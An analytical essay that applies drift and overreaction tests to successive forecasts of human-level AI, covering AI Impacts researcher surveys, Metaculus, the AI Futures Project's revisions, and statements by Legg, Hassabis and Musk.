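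A predictable drift in forecasts suggests that forecasters are using evidence badly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2035 and expects next year's results to change this to either 70% or 30%. The average of the possible future probabilities, weighted by their likelihood, should equal the present one, so 40% makes sense only if the chance of moving to 70% is 25% (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4). A forecaster who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely should already say 50%. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to keep postponing the date should already give a later one.

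Forecasters who overreact to new evidence tend to reverse their revisions soon afterwards. If they use evidence well, the squared changes in a probability, added up from the first forecast p to the final outcome of 0 or 1, should average p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A swing from 50% to 20% and back adds 0.18, so several such swings would suggest overreaction.

Applied to the best-known series, the drift test gives very different results:

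| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, all tasks | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 (in 2022) | −0.2 |
| Researchers, all tasks | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | −13 |
| Researchers, all occupations | 2138 (in 2016) | 2164 (in 2022) | +4 |
| Researchers, all occupations | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) | −48 |
| Metaculus | About 2070 (around 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) | −8 |
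| Eli Lifland | 2060 (in 2021) | 2031 (in April 2025) | −8 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 (in April 2025) | Start of 2035 (in January 2026) | +5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2027 (in January 2025) | End of 2030 (in January 2026) | +3.5 |
| Shane Legg | About 2028 (in 2009) | About 2028 (in 2025) | 0 |
| Demis Hassabis | About 2030 (in early 2026) | About 2029 (in October 2026) | −1 |
| Elon Musk | End of 2025 (in 2024) | End of 2026 or 2027 (in January 2026) | +0.5 to +1 |

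### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outdo human workers at every task. Half the participants gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and the others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

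The date by which researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed at first. In the 2016 survey it was 2061, 45 years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 for the next survey, a figure later reports changed to 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a much earlier date, 2047, for the October 2023 survey, with a 10% chance by 2027.

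OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both were evidence of progress, but ChatGPT also drew far more attention to abilities that language models already had. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences and journals instead of two, and had 2,778 respondents, up from 738, so some of the 13-year shift may come from asking different people.

A second question in the same surveys asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. According to a prediction-market page about the next survey, the answer was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all occupations moved 26 years later while the date for all tasks moved a year earlier. The same news about AI could hardly have justified both changes, so much of the movement in the occupations date is probably noise.

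The gap between the two questions is even harder to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to reach the second milestone 69 years after the first, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it to take 104 years. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring employers to adopt the machines, but the question was about feasibility. Respondents may think of harder things when they picture a whole job than when they picture a list of tasks.

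The forecast reported from the survey therefore depends on which question is used. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting that the median expert gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Journalists using only the question about tasks could report a 50% chance by 2047 from the same survey.

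Even with the definition held constant, forecasts can differ by ten to fifteen years depending on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities, according to Sarma and colleagues. The expected date moved by about as much between 2022 and 2023, but question framing doesn't explain that change because the two surveys were very similar. Framing makes the forecast date itself doubtful, so a change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative.

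Changes between surveys with different wording are much less useful. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an earlier poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That poll had different respondents and a different question from the AI Impacts surveys, so differences in the results may not reflect any change of mind. Read as a single series, the results would suggest that experts became more pessimistic by a decade or two before 2016 and then more optimistic again.

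AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the survey's median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2026. Researchers' forecast for mathematics was still about 28 years too late after all their revisions, which suggests that they had reacted too slowly.

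### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus has long-running questions about when a "weak" and a "strong" form of AGI will arrive, and the strong form includes tests of robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on these questions fell from about fifty years away to about five over roughly five years. The expected date therefore moved about eight years earlier for each year that passed.

The date could have fallen so steeply because of a few large surprises, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, or because the crowd kept reacting too slowly. If forecasters could see the date falling steadily, they should have moved their estimate at once to where they expected it to end up. The crowd's membership also changes, and a question that stays open for years may attract newcomers who already expect AI soon. Whatever the cause, the trend can't continue, because another fall of eight years from a date five years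 away would put the arrival in the past.

### The AI Futures Project's reversals

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with others, have published their past median forecasts for AGI, with reasons for most of the changes. By AGI they now mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older forecasts don't fit this definition. For example, Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 forecast of 2027 was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

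Lifland moved the expected date of human-level AI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because people who work on AI and its safety tend to favour them. The discount was reasonable in principle but turned out to be much too large.

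Lifland said the move to 2050 in July 2022 came from having badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which is a good example of learning from a failed forecast. The move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Such people's opinions are evidence only if they know something the forecaster doesn't.

Both forecasters then moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 during 2025, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035 in nine months. Both dates slipped by much more time than had passed, partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. Another reason was a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of that difference came from a lower estimate of how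 much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

The expected dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

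One of their August methods shows how sensitive these dates are to the assumed doubling time. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

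In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. All of them now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

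The drift test doesn't show a steady bias here, because the expected dates have moved both earlier and later. It does suggest that the December 2025 revision overcorrected when it lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research, since that estimate had to be raised eleven months later. One reversal isn't enough to establish a habit of overcorrecting.

Their critics disagree about what went wrong in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some are now overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show how quickly an AI that excels at research would match experts in other fields, where data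 may be harder to collect. This is a good objection to moving both dates by the same amount, but it applies much less to the forecast about AI researchers.

### Legg, Hassabis and Musk

Shane Legg's forecast has been unusually stable. Aigazine describes a probability curve he published in 2009, with the most likely date in the mid-2020s and an average of about 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still gave 2028 sixteen years later. Digg reported in November 2026 that he had raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%.

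However, the definition may have changed. Legg now expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If his 2009 forecast was for full AGI, the date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034, a slope of 0.2 to 0.4, which the passage of time could explain. There is also a selection effect, because people rediscovered the 2009 curve after it had begun to look good, while forecasters of that period who held just as firmly to a worse date get less attention.

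Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has moved his date closer. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that early in 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, and by October in two to three. Reports of his earlier figures differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, a target similar to Legg's, but his forecast is several years earlier.

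"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said. A series of surprises could explain his past revisions, but if he also expects the next revision to bring the date of human-level AI closer, he should change his estimate now.

Musk has repeatedly forecast that human-level AI, or something beyond it, is about one or two years away. If the chance of success were the same every year, it would be reasonable to move the expected date back one year for each year that passes (a slope of 1). But with a median wait of one year, there would be only a 25% chance of waiting more than two, and each further miss makes the one-year estimate less believable. Musk has kept repeating it with similar confidence, so he appears to have learned little from the misses.

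### Whether forecasters follow evidence or mood

The best argument that evidence caused the recent shortening of timelines is that measured progress has repeatedly exceeded forecasts made shortly before. Todd reports that most forecasters on an expert panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July. These results gave people who had expected slower progress good reason to move their dates earlier.

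The AI Futures Project's longer timelines in 2025 also support this argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later when progress fell behind their scenario, although this invited embarrassing headlines. They now want AI companies to pause or slow down, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate how close human-level AI is.

The opposing argument is that much of the evidence and many of the forecasts come from the same small group of people, who influence each other and often profit from high expectations. Even forecasting models built outside AI companies depend partly on those companies for their inputs. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take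 part.

People inside AI companies expect more of AI than people outside them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Staff have seen unreleased models, which would justify a difference, but they also chose to work there and gain if the company succeeds. Neither study can separate these explanations.

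The record so far suggests that commercial interest makes forecasts modestly too early. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and calculated that developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, who have no product to sell, made larger errors by predicting progress too late. Mood is harder to rule out as an influence, particularly on the researchers' sudden 13-year shift in 2023 and on people who changed their dates after talking to friends.

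A disappointing result would tell us more than another good one about whether people are following evidence or enthusiasm, because good results would lead both groups to shorten their timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an AI that can replace human researchers expires at the end of that year.

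METR could also repeat its measurement at Anthropic before then. If it found that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.2, down from 1.7, forecasters should postpone their dates by about as much as they brought them forward in November 2026. Those who kept the same dates, or added a year with the same confidence, would not be following the evidence.
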